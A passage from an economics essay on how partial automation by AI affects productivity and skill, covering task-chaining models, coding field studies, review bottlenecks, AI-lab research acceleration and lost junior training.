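Because task qualities multiply, firms can also find it worthwhile to automate several tasks at once but not one alone. Suppose a worker does each of a job's four tasks at quality 1, so output is 1. A machine has quality 1.5 and costs 3 units of output per task. Automating one task raises output to about 3.6, a gain of 2.6, which is less than the machine's price. Automating two raises output to 9, a gain of 8 for a price of 6.

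In this example, as machines slowly improve, a firm would automate nothing until their quality reached about 1.32, and would then automate two tasks at once.

The size of these gains depends on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time spent. A lawyer who spends twice as long checking a contract probably doesn't make it twice as good. If extra time brings diminishing returns, the gain from focusing on fewer tasks is smaller, and a modest loss of skill can cancel it.

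Some field evidence suggests that concentrating on fewer tasks makes workers more productive. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment in which supermarket cashiers alternated between their usual job of scanning and taking payment and one in which they only scanned. They scanned over 10% faster when they didn't have to take payment. The researchers ruled out learning and differences between customers as explanations, and concluded that the cashiers put more effort into scanning when they had less other work to do.

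Supermarket work is a favourable case for this effect, because taking payment teaches a cashier little about scanning. An experiment that moves people back and forth between job designs would also tend to miss any benefit of variety that takes longer to appear, like the one at the Japanese bank.

Imas's newsletter gives another reason for late jumps, one that doesn't depend on learning or multiplying qualities. Suppose that automating one task costs $10 million. A firm has a stronger reason to spend the money if that is the last task in the job, because it then saves the whole wage, than if nineteen other tasks remain and it still needs the worker. This argument is weaker for large firms, which can often give the remaining tasks of ten half-idle workers to five of them.

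### When one check covers several steps

People also spend time telling an AI system what to do and checking the result, and this time may matter more than any change in their skills. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does a single step, a person has to check it. If AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the person checks only the final result.

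Consider a data scientist who finds data, analyses them and drafts a report. Suppose that instructing the AI and checking its work takes an hour per attempt, whether it does one step or all three. The AI always succeeds at the analysis and the report, but it finds the right data only 80% of the time. The data scientist can find them by hand in an hour, whereas using the AI for that step alone would take 1.25 hours on average.

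The data scientist should nevertheless let the AI find the data. Doing that step by hand and giving the AI the other two takes two hours. Giving the AI all three takes 1.25 hours on average, because one check of the report covers all three steps. A firm that compared people and machines step by step would wrongly have the data scientist find the data.

If failures at different steps are independent, the expected time for a chain is

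t / (q1 · q2 · … · qn)

where t is the time for one attempt, including the check, and each q is the probability that the AI succeeds at that step. Long chains are very sensitive to reliability. With ten steps and an 80% success rate at each, the AI needs more than nine attempts on average. At 95% it needs fewer than two.

An example in the paper shows how this can concentrate the gains. A process has a short step that needs an expensive worker and is hard for AI, followed by a long, simpler step. Done by hand, the process costs 18 units. As the AI's quality, measured from 0 to 1, rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the simpler step, and cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Beyond 0.77, one cheaper worker can supervise both steps as a chain. Cost then falls to about 4.2 at a quality of 0.9 and to 2 at 1.

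That steep fall depends on the cheaper worker being able to tell whether the final result is right without knowing how to do the hard step. This is sometimes plausible, such as when a program either runs or crashes. It's less plausible for the data scientist's report, which may look convincing even if the AI used the wrong data. If people miss such errors, skipping the intermediate checks saves time but leaves mistakes in the finished work.

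The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where much of the work that suits AI falls into one block of preparation, with tutoring, where it alternates with responses to a student. In a stylised job, ten steps each take five hours by hand. AI can reliably do half of them, with one hour of supervision for each uninterrupted run of AI steps. The job takes 30 hours if the AI steps alternate with the manual ones, and 26 if the AI steps come together.

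To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations with two other sources. One was a set of human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and the other was the AI company Anthropic's data on which tasks people used its Claude models for. The database doesn't list tasks in the order in which people do them, so the researchers asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to arrange them. They report three main findings:

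- Tasks done with AI tended to be next to one another. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, which was longer than in random rearrangements of the same tasks.
- Among occupations with similar shares of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for fewer tasks where the suitable ones were more scattered. A rise of 0.1 in an index of scatter, which has a maximum of 1, went with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI.
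- When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for one if they used it for the task just before or after. The difference was about 12 percentage points for each neighbour at first, and 4 to 6 points in comparisons within the same family of occupations or type of activity. Tasks two places away then made almost no difference.

The second finding is the least secure. The index of scatter includes tasks that AI can speed up only with extra software, but the measure of how many tasks suit AI excludes them. An occupation with many such tasks therefore tends to score low on scatter partly because more of its work suits AI. When the researchers used the same narrow definition for both measures, they found no clear effect of scatter.

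The other findings fit the theory but also have simpler explanations. Neighbouring tasks are often alike, so an AI system that can do one can probably do the next. The researchers don't claim that the relationships are causal. An average run of 1.45 tasks suggests that most runs were a single task, in which case chaining had saved few checks so far. The data cover AI use, not the time or money it saved, so they can't show whether the gains are convex.

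### Telling the explanations apart

All three theories can explain a late jump in adoption, so seeing one is only weak evidence for any of them over the others. They differ more in what they predict for the people who keep part of the job.

| Observation | Lost learning (Trammell) | O-ring (Gans and Goldfarb) | Task chaining (Demirer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done per hour on the remaining tasks | Falls | Stays the same, but each task gets more hours | Stays the same |
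| Tasks that firms automate together | Those that help people learn one another | Those whose qualities multiply | Those that follow one another |
| Why firms leave a capable machine unused | Workers need the practice | One machine alone doesn't repay its price | An isolated step needs its own check |
| What would increase the gain most | Helping workers understand the machine's output | Better machines for other tasks in the job | More reliable machines and fewer checks |

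A good experiment would give two groups of programmers equally good code and the same amount of time to debug it. One group would have written its own code, and the other would receive code from an AI system. If the second group found fewer errors despite having equal time and code quality, the likely explanation would be that it missed the learning that comes from writing the code. A third group, given AI code and extra time to debug it, would show how much the benefit of focusing on debugging makes up for that lost learning. Trammell regards a recent experiment by Shen and Tamkin as support for the lost-learning effect.

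Outside the laboratory, researchers would have to follow the same workers before and after a firm automates. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks for records of how long people spend on each task, measures of how well they do the tasks they keep, and evidence on whether firms adopt tools in batches. Time records alone could be misleading. If programmers spend longer on debugging after AI takes over the coding, they may be struggling with unfamiliar code or using the time they saved to debug more thoroughly.

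Which tasks firms automate together could also help distinguish lost learning from chaining. Doing one task can teach workers a lot about another that is far away in the working process, such as designing a product and handling complaints about it a year later. If firms automated both of these tasks or neither, that would favour lost learning. If they automated adjacent steps together even when the steps were unrelated, that would favour chaining.

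### Whether the loss would last

Trammell's argument is weaker if jobs contain several tasks for reasons other than learning. Demirer and colleagues attribute such jobs to the time people lose when they pass work to one another. In their model, a firm may employ one versatile worker instead of two specialists just to avoid this delay, even if learning one task doesn't help with the other. So jobs with many tasks are poor evidence that φ is low.

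Even if φ is low at first, it could rise if an AI system explained how its code works, used a consistent style or marked the parts where its confidence is lowest. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 would shorten the programmer's day from 8 hours to 5.3, without the system getting any better at writing code. Raising it to 1 would save another 1.3 hours. Gains could therefore begin well before AI can do the whole job, and the first improvements in φ beyond the break-even point would be the most valuable.

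The machine's work could also need less correction. If AI code had half as many errors as the programmer's, debugging might take 2/φ hours, and the job would take four hours even if the programmer debugged at half speed. Code with more errors, or subtler ones, would take longer to debug than in the original example.

People can get better at reviewing, too. A programmer who debugs AI code all day gets twice as much practice at it as one who spends half the day writing code. Many programmers already maintain software that somebody else wrote, and AI code may be no less familiar to them than their usual work. The case for a low φ is stronger where people normally do a piece of work from beginning to end.

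The effect also depends on what kind of knowledge the programmer loses. Programmers lack knowledge of a particular program as soon as somebody else writes it, though a good explanation may make up for that. General programming skill fades more slowly, and an experienced person may keep enough of it for years. An estimate of φ from the first months after automation could therefore be too favourable, especially if the firm later replaces its experienced staff with people who have never written much code.

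Firms can also change the job itself. Gans describes a hospital where a radiologist reads scans and advises other doctors, while a technical employee checks how well the software performs. Once AI reads the scans, the hospital could have one person both advise doctors and check the software, or keep two specialists. The combined job might preserve some of what the radiologist used to learn from reading scans, since checking the software means looking at its mistakes. Two specialists might each work faster, but the one advising other doctors would have less contact with the scans.

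## What partial automation has done in software work

Software development provides the best evidence on the effects of automating part of a job. Within a few years, AI tools have come to do much of the coding, while people still decide what to build and check much of the result. Developers also work on platforms that record who wrote and reviewed each change and when it reached users.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

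*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment that Trammell cites as support for lost learning, which took about an hour per person. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. A random half of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

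Shen and Tamkin report that the programmers with the assistant scored 17% lower, although the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15% of the available points. The assistant also didn't save a significant amount of time, and some people spent as long as eleven minutes writing questions to it. Without the time limit, the results would probably have shown a small saving, because four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, but the others had struggled with details of Python that had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details before the main experiment.

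The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code, though the groups were small and the breakdown by type of question was exploratory. People without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves, which is probably how they learned to debug. This is close to the mechanism in Trammell's coding example.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns.

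| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
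| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored far higher. If the way they worked caused the difference in scores, people could keep much of the learning with little extra time. But people chose how to work, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. A group of two people is also too small to support much of a conclusion.

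The experiment supports the claim that writing code teaches people things they need for debugging, which is one step in the argument for cross-task learning. It doesn't provide a value for φ, the debugging speed in Trammell's example, because the quiz didn't measure how fast participants could debug. The quiz tested general knowledge of Trio, but a programmer who debugs AI code also lacks knowledge of that particular program. Nobody measured the participants' later work, and a single session with a new library is weak evidence about programmers who already know their tools.

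Newer AI systems could change the result in either direction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents (AI systems that carry out longer tasks on their own) because people no longer have to think about what to ask. But better systems also leave fewer errors to debug, so the missing knowledge might matter less.

### More code, but not much more finished software

If people debug or check AI code more slowly, a team could write far more code without finishing much more software. Field studies have found this pattern, although it could have other causes.

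Code passes through several stages before anyone uses it. Developers save small changes, called commits, and combine them into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. A colleague normally reviews the pull request before the team merges it. The team periodically packages the merged code as a release. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one task that shows up in finished output.

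Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured pass-through at 718 firms, using records from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some took longer over legal and security approval. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not adopted them at the time. Assistants that suggest code had small effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%.

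Yet the firms that adopted agents did not complete significantly more of the items in their project-tracking systems. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, so at most about half of the gain in pull requests carried over to completed items. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each item should take an engineer and found no increase, so there is no sign that larger items are hiding a real gain. Firms could also have used the gain to employ fewer people. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but among engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a modest cut in engineering teams remains possible.

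Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger gains in code, but again a smaller gain in finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only 30%.

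| Measure | Agents at 718 firms | All three kinds of tool on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +20% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | not measured | +50% |
| Finished output | no significant rise | +30% (releases) |

The two columns differ so much partly because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopts a tool, including people who never open it. The GitHub figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Because the less active developers gained most, total code rose by less than the table suggests.

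Counting releases may understate output, because each release may now contain more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The supply of new apps had grown since mid-2025, quickly in some and hardly at all in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

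Complementarity between code and human effort can explain such low pass-through without any loss of skill. Suppose AI multiplies output at one stage by A. In the model of Demirer, Musolff and Yang, output at the next stage is then multiplied by

G = (θ · A^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

where θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ is the substitutability between code and human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so the two are strong complements. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The gain shrinks again at every later stage.

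The formula assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. But developers might use the time they save to do more review, just as drafters in the law office could move to checking. If they have already begun to, part of the 30% rise in releases came from that extra review effort, and the true σ is probably even lower than 0.25.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

One software company roughly doubled its output of merged code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there and found that pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

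The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests is still a poor measure of the code's value. The company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

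AI probably caused less than the full doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and found that output rose by about 12% when someone started using AI, and by more as they used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the total gain was roughly 1.5 times. The rest of the rise reached everyone at once in early 2026. Better models or automated review may have caused some of it, but nobody can separate their effects from those of other changes at the company.

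The extra gain from greater use looks like learning by doing. The amount of AI code a developer had produced predicted the gain better than the number of months since they started, as a learning curve would imply. But productive developers also accumulate more AI code, so the causation could run the other way. The average gain also didn't rise steadily, going from 32% after three months to 27% after six and 41% after nine. Within these averages, the heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing.

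Adoption also raised output much more in newer code, by 44% in repositories (project stores) created since 2022 compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. An earlier trial that He and colleagues cite found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. Knowledge of how a program fits together may matter more in old code, which would fit the lost-learning account. But the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology, which AI may handle better.

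### Why review became the bottleneck

At the same company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews at firms that adopted agents, with more comments and a larger share of changes that needed revision. This may be because developers became less familiar with the code, the code got worse, or reviewers had too much to do.

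Queues alone can cause long delays. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day on average and receives eight. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average pull request takes half a day from arrival to completion. If the number received rises by one eighth, to nine a day, the average time doubles to a whole day, even though the code is as good as before and the reviewer understands it equally well.

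However, a general queue should delay all pull requests equally, but AI-written ones took longer. He et al. compared them with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review, and then took about 20% longer to finish. He et al. still favour overloaded reviewers as the explanation, because the AI-written changes drew more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. That could be right if busy reviewers leave AI-written code until last. Otherwise, something about the code, or about what its author knew, must have caused the delay.

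The evidence on whether the code got worse is mixed. Chen and Stratton found a rise in revisions, which suggests that it did. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But reversals only reflect faults that somebody notices, and the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, so people were looking less hard. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

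Lost familiarity could explain why reviewers wrote more comments without asking for more revisions. They may have been asking questions that the developer who submitted the code couldn't easily answer, not having written it. Neither study reports whether the comments were questions or corrections. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, which suggests that understanding the code takes effort.

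Review delays are a poor measure of the loss in Trammell's example, where the same person writes and debugs the code. Reviewers were checking other people's code long before AI, so automation did not deprive them of the experience of writing it. It may have reduced what authors can tell reviewers about a change, and perhaps reviewers' own general knowledge of the program. Queueing is the most convincing explanation for the overall slowdown at the company. The additional delay for AI-written changes is harder to explain, though records of how long authors take to answer reviewers' questions would help.

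The company dealt with the queue mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Among changes that still got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours at first, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than about 73 in 2026. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had made with AI closed without any explicit review, and closed faster than others. A team can quickly remove this kind of bottleneck by deciding to do without the check, but output then rises before any resulting faults appear.

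### AI laboratories as a test case

Companies that build AI give conflicting reports on whether it has sped up their own research. They might be expected to get past these bottlenecks first, because they have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

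A few weeks later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. If each advance takes more research effort than the last, AI might do much of the work and still only keep progress at its old rate. A steadily rising index doesn't show how slowly it would have risen without AI. The October report is still the stronger evidence on whether progress accelerated, because it compares the rate with an earlier one.

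OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, or they may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved.

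If an agent succeeds at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and its failures are independent, it would complete about 20% of projects that need one of each. People would have to finish the rest. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports faster coding and more experiments but says that overall progress probably lags behind those measures.

The best evidence of a larger effect comes from Anthropic. The evaluation group METR had access to internal company information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to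 research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more.

Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, low pass-through is not permanent in software work, or at least not in AI research. The field studies also describe older tools. The GitHub developers had adopted theirs by the end of 2025, and even the data on the company with the target end in April 2026. The low pass-through in these studies could be the early part of a convex path, although DeepMind's steady index is a reason not to assume so.

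### From single tasks to whole projects

If gains are convex, most of the saving may come only when AI can do the last few tasks, so the share of tasks it can do is a poor guide to how much it saves. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether AI can do those last tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

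An agent's success rate on whole projects can rise steeply when its success rate on single steps rises much less. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. A success rate of 2.5% for the project then implies about 69% for each step, and 41.3% implies about 92%. The rate per step rises by about a third, while the rate for whole projects rises more than sixteenfold. At 98% per step, the agent would finish about 82% of projects.

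When an agent finishes a whole project, nobody has to take over halfway, so lost cross-task learning matters only if someone has to judge or repair the result. But clients don't know in advance which projects will succeed, so they still have to spend time checking. Suppose a project takes a person 20 hours, checking an agent's attempt takes two, and the person has to start over if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first takes 21.5 hours on average, so a sensible client wouldn't bother. Trying the agent first saves time only when the success rate is above 10%. The average saving is 2.2 hours at 21% and 6.3 hours at 41.3%, so roughly doubling the success rate almost triples the saving.

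Real clients could do better because they can often repair a failed attempt, or worse because they may accept a bad one. The index also covers many kinds of freelance work besides software, and a freelance project is easier to hand over than a change to a program that hundreds of people maintain. The two hours of checking also depend on the client having someone who can tell good work from bad, which people mostly learn by doing the work themselves.

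## When automation removes the work people learn from

If AI agents take over the work that juniors do, experienced people can still judge the results, but nobody is learning to replace them. In Trammell's coding example, the lost learning slows the programmer down the same afternoon. Automating junior work could bring gains early, while the harm from lost learning may take ten years to appear and may fall on a firm that had nothing to do with the decision.

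### How one technology can lead to two outcomes

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models a career in two stages. People start as workers, gain skill from the tasks they do, and later move permanently into management. Managers maintain the "frontier", the full range of tasks the economy performs, including new products and ideas. Automation technology helps managers do this, but it can also replace workers on existing tasks, starting with those best suited to it.

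Workers' skill grows at the rate

φ = δ · (f − τ*)

where f is the range of all tasks, τ* is the range that machines do, and δ is how much people learn from a given range of work. Cheaper technology tends to raise τ*, which slows learning, but it may also raise f, which speeds learning up.

Two different situations can sustain themselves. If workers learn quickly, they put off becoming managers because they are still getting more valuable. Skilled labour is plentiful and cheap, so firms have less reason to automate, and many tasks remain to learn from. If workers learn slowly, they become managers almost immediately, with little skill. The few remaining workers are expensive, so firms automate most tasks, which leaves little to learn from.

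In a simplified version of the model, both situations solve the same equation:

1 − φ/φ̄ = (1/ε̄) · ln(1 − φ/χ) − ln q̄

The left side is the amount of automation that would produce a learning rate of φ, where φ̄ is the rate with no automation. The right side is the amount firms would choose at that learning rate. It depends on the rescaled price of the technology (q̄), the rate at which people leave the workforce (χ), and how quickly the technology gets worse at less suitable tasks (ε̄). As φ rises, the left side falls linearly and the right side falls increasingly steeply, so they can cross twice.

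The table shows solutions to the equation for invented values, with φ̄ equal to 1.25χ and ε̄ equal to 4. Learning rates are percentages of χ, which φ must stay below.

| Price of the technology (index) | Learning rate, high-learning outcome | Learning rate, low-learning outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 42 |
| 90 | 92 | 19 |
| 82 | 95 | 0 |

The same fall in the price of technology speeds up learning in one economy and ends it in the other. Afrouzi and colleagues call the second outcome a human-capital trap. In their full model, skilled managers can use cheaper technology to create new tasks, while managers with little skill can't do much with it.

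In their numerical example, output rises in both outcomes as the technology gets cheaper, and the economy in the low-learning trap falls only modestly behind. Workers are much worse off in the trap, while profits are almost the same in both outcomes. The example uses assumed values rather than estimates, but it suggests that a trap could harm workers a great deal without explaining much of a slowdown in productivity.

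The April 2026 version doesn't determine which outcome an economy will reach. In a revision from summer 2026, Afrouzi and colleagues find that the economy follows a single path, and that where it ends can depend on the skill people already have. New tasks matter more than automation while the technology is fairly expensive, so learning increases at first as the price falls. Once the technology is very cheap, automation matters more and human skill collapses. The claim that cheaper technology keeps helping a high-learning economy therefore holds only down to a certain price.

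### Why firms don't protect the training they rely on

Arrow's incentive problem arises here too, because a firm that keeps its junior work for people pays the full cost but shares the benefit of better managers with every firm that recruits from the same pool. Afrouzi and colleagues also rule out a bargain in which workers accept lower pay in return for better training. One worker among many can't give up enough pay to change what the firm automates, and each would rather the others took the pay cut. Profits barely differ between the two outcomes, so a firm would also see little warning in its accounts.

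A tax on the technology would discourage managers from using it to create tasks as well as to automate them. In the April model, the best policy taxes the profits from automated tasks and subsidises spending on the frontier at the same rate.

Automation can reduce output even if people account for all the downsides of their decisions. In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia's *Immiserizing Automation* (2026), people choose between an ordinary job and a career in which they must work as juniors before becoming seniors. Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. People value money less the longer they wait for it, so the career can become less attractive even if its total lifetime pay rises.

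With suitable values in the model's formula, juniors earn 40 and seniors earn 60. If someone starting out values future senior pay at two thirds of its amount, the career is worth 80 to them. A machine that lowers junior pay to 36 raises senior pay to about 64, which reduces the value of the career to about 79. Fewer people then choose it, and the economy ends up with fewer experienced workers. A much cheaper machine that lowers junior pay to 10 would raise senior pay to about 151 and the value of the career to about 111. In this model, technologies that barely pay for themselves are therefore the most likely to reduce long-run output.

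Asriyan and colleagues find some support for this in US data on robots, which took over junior tasks more than senior ones. In industries where automation was concentrated in junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of employees rose more, and pay came to rise more steeply with age. In their model, fitted to the US economy, realistic savings from robots raised total output, but people leaving the labour force cancelled almost all of the GDP growth.

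### Learning from better or worse experts

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, focuses on who teaches the next generation. In the paper's 2026 revision, novices do routine tasks for an expert and pick up tacit knowledge, the know-how an expert can't fully write down. Each novice later becomes as skilled as that expert. The economy grows because the best experts each train more than one novice, so their methods gradually replace weaker ones.

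If machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices. The other novices still find jobs, but they work with less skilled experts and learn less from them. Growth can therefore slow even though the number of entry-level jobs stays the same and every novice gets as much practice as before.

Let n be the number of novices each expert employed before automation, Δ the number that machines replace, and m/h the productivity of a machine relative to a novice. After t periods, the ratio of output with automation to output without it is

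(m/h)^Δ · (1 − Δ/n)^(−(1−θ)) · (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

where θ is larger when very skilled experts are less rare. The first term is the gain from better machines. The second is the gain from displaced novices joining experts who previously had no staff. Both gains arrive at once and stay the same size. The third term starts at 1 and shrinks every period, as the best methods spread more slowly.

In Ide's illustration, a machine is twice as productive as a novice, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2, and θ is 0.5. Output immediately rises 68% above what it would have been without automation. That lead shrinks to 41% after one period and 19% after two, and by the third it is gone. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate implies, annual growth falls from about 2.7% to 0.9%. These values illustrate the shape of the path and are not a forecast.

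The 2025 version includes a rough estimate for the United States. It assumes that people spend twenty years as novices and twenty as experts, and that passing on tacit knowledge accounts for about two thirds of growth. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would then lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% by about 0.35. Ide combined these losses with other economists' forecasts of one-off gains from AI, 0.71% in the cautious case and 7% in the optimistic one. In the cautious case, slower growth would cancel the gain within 15 years, and by 2100 output would be 2.7% lower than without AI. In the optimistic case, the gain would last up to 20 years, and output in 2100 would be 14% lower.

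Ide presents this exercise as neither a calibration nor a forecast, and it leaves out any help AI gives to innovation. It also assumes that people will still be passing on the knowledge that matters in 2100, which is a strong assumption because AI could change that.

The result also depends on which tasks machines take over. A junior lawyer may learn almost nothing from numbering documents, but a lot from drafting a clause and seeing a partner rewrite it. In Ide's model, automating work that involves no useful contact with an expert raises efficiency without slowing the spread of knowledge. Such automation can speed that spread if it lets experts take on more projects.

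Some evidence suggests that early mentors matter. In one study Ide cites, young engineers at a large American company received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. In another, economists who graduated in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. Neither study involved automation, so they support only this step of the argument.

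### When experts can teach more people

Automation also saves experts time, which they may use to run more projects. The number of novices an expert teaches is the number on each project divided by the share of the expert's time that each project takes, so it rises only if automation cuts that share by a larger percentage than it cuts the number of novices per project.

For example, an expert has 40 hours a week for supervision, and each project has ten novices and takes ten of those hours. Machines then start doing half of the tasks.

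| Situation | Supervision per project | Projects | Novices taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 hours | 4 | 40 |
| Machines need half as much supervision as novices | 7.5 hours | 5.3 | 27 |
| Machines need no supervision | 5 hours | 8 | 40 |
| Machines need none, and the remaining novices need half as much each | 2.5 hours | 16 | 80 |

If supervision times simply add up, even a machine that never needs checking only restores the original number of novices. To raise that number, automation must also make the remaining people easier to supervise, perhaps because fewer tasks need coordinating.

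The machines also have to be much more productive than novices. Ide's parameter η sets how supervision times combine, and it has to be below 1 for automation to increase the number of novices. If η is 0.5 and machines already do half of the tasks, automating a little more increases the number of novices only if machines are more than nine times as productive as novices. That may be plausible for some AI systems, but the expert also needs enough clients for the extra projects, and someone with 80 novices probably teaches each of them less well than someone with 40. Ide reads the early evidence on generative AI as showing mainly displacement.

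### Skills gained and lost while working with AI

AI can also do some of the teaching. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced a tool that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little. New agents also improved faster, and after two months with the tool they performed about as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

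Some of the improvement lasted through system outages, when agents had to write replies without the tool's suggestions. This is good evidence that they had learned something, since the improvement would have disappeared during outages if the tool had only been doing the work for them. The tool was built from past conversations, including those of the best agents, so people who had never worked with those agents could learn their methods. In Ide's terms, it gave novices access to better experts.

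Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. A few months later, in examinations they carried out without AI, they found one in 22.4%. If exposure to AI caused the fall, even experts can lose skill within months. But the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods.

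The difference may come from how people used the tools. Support agents still had to understand the customer's problem and decide whether a suggested reply made sense. The colonoscopy system marked suspicious areas on the screen, so doctors may have got used to searching less carefully. This explanation fits Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher than those who had it write everything. Neither workplace study followed people long enough to show what happens over a career.

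### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

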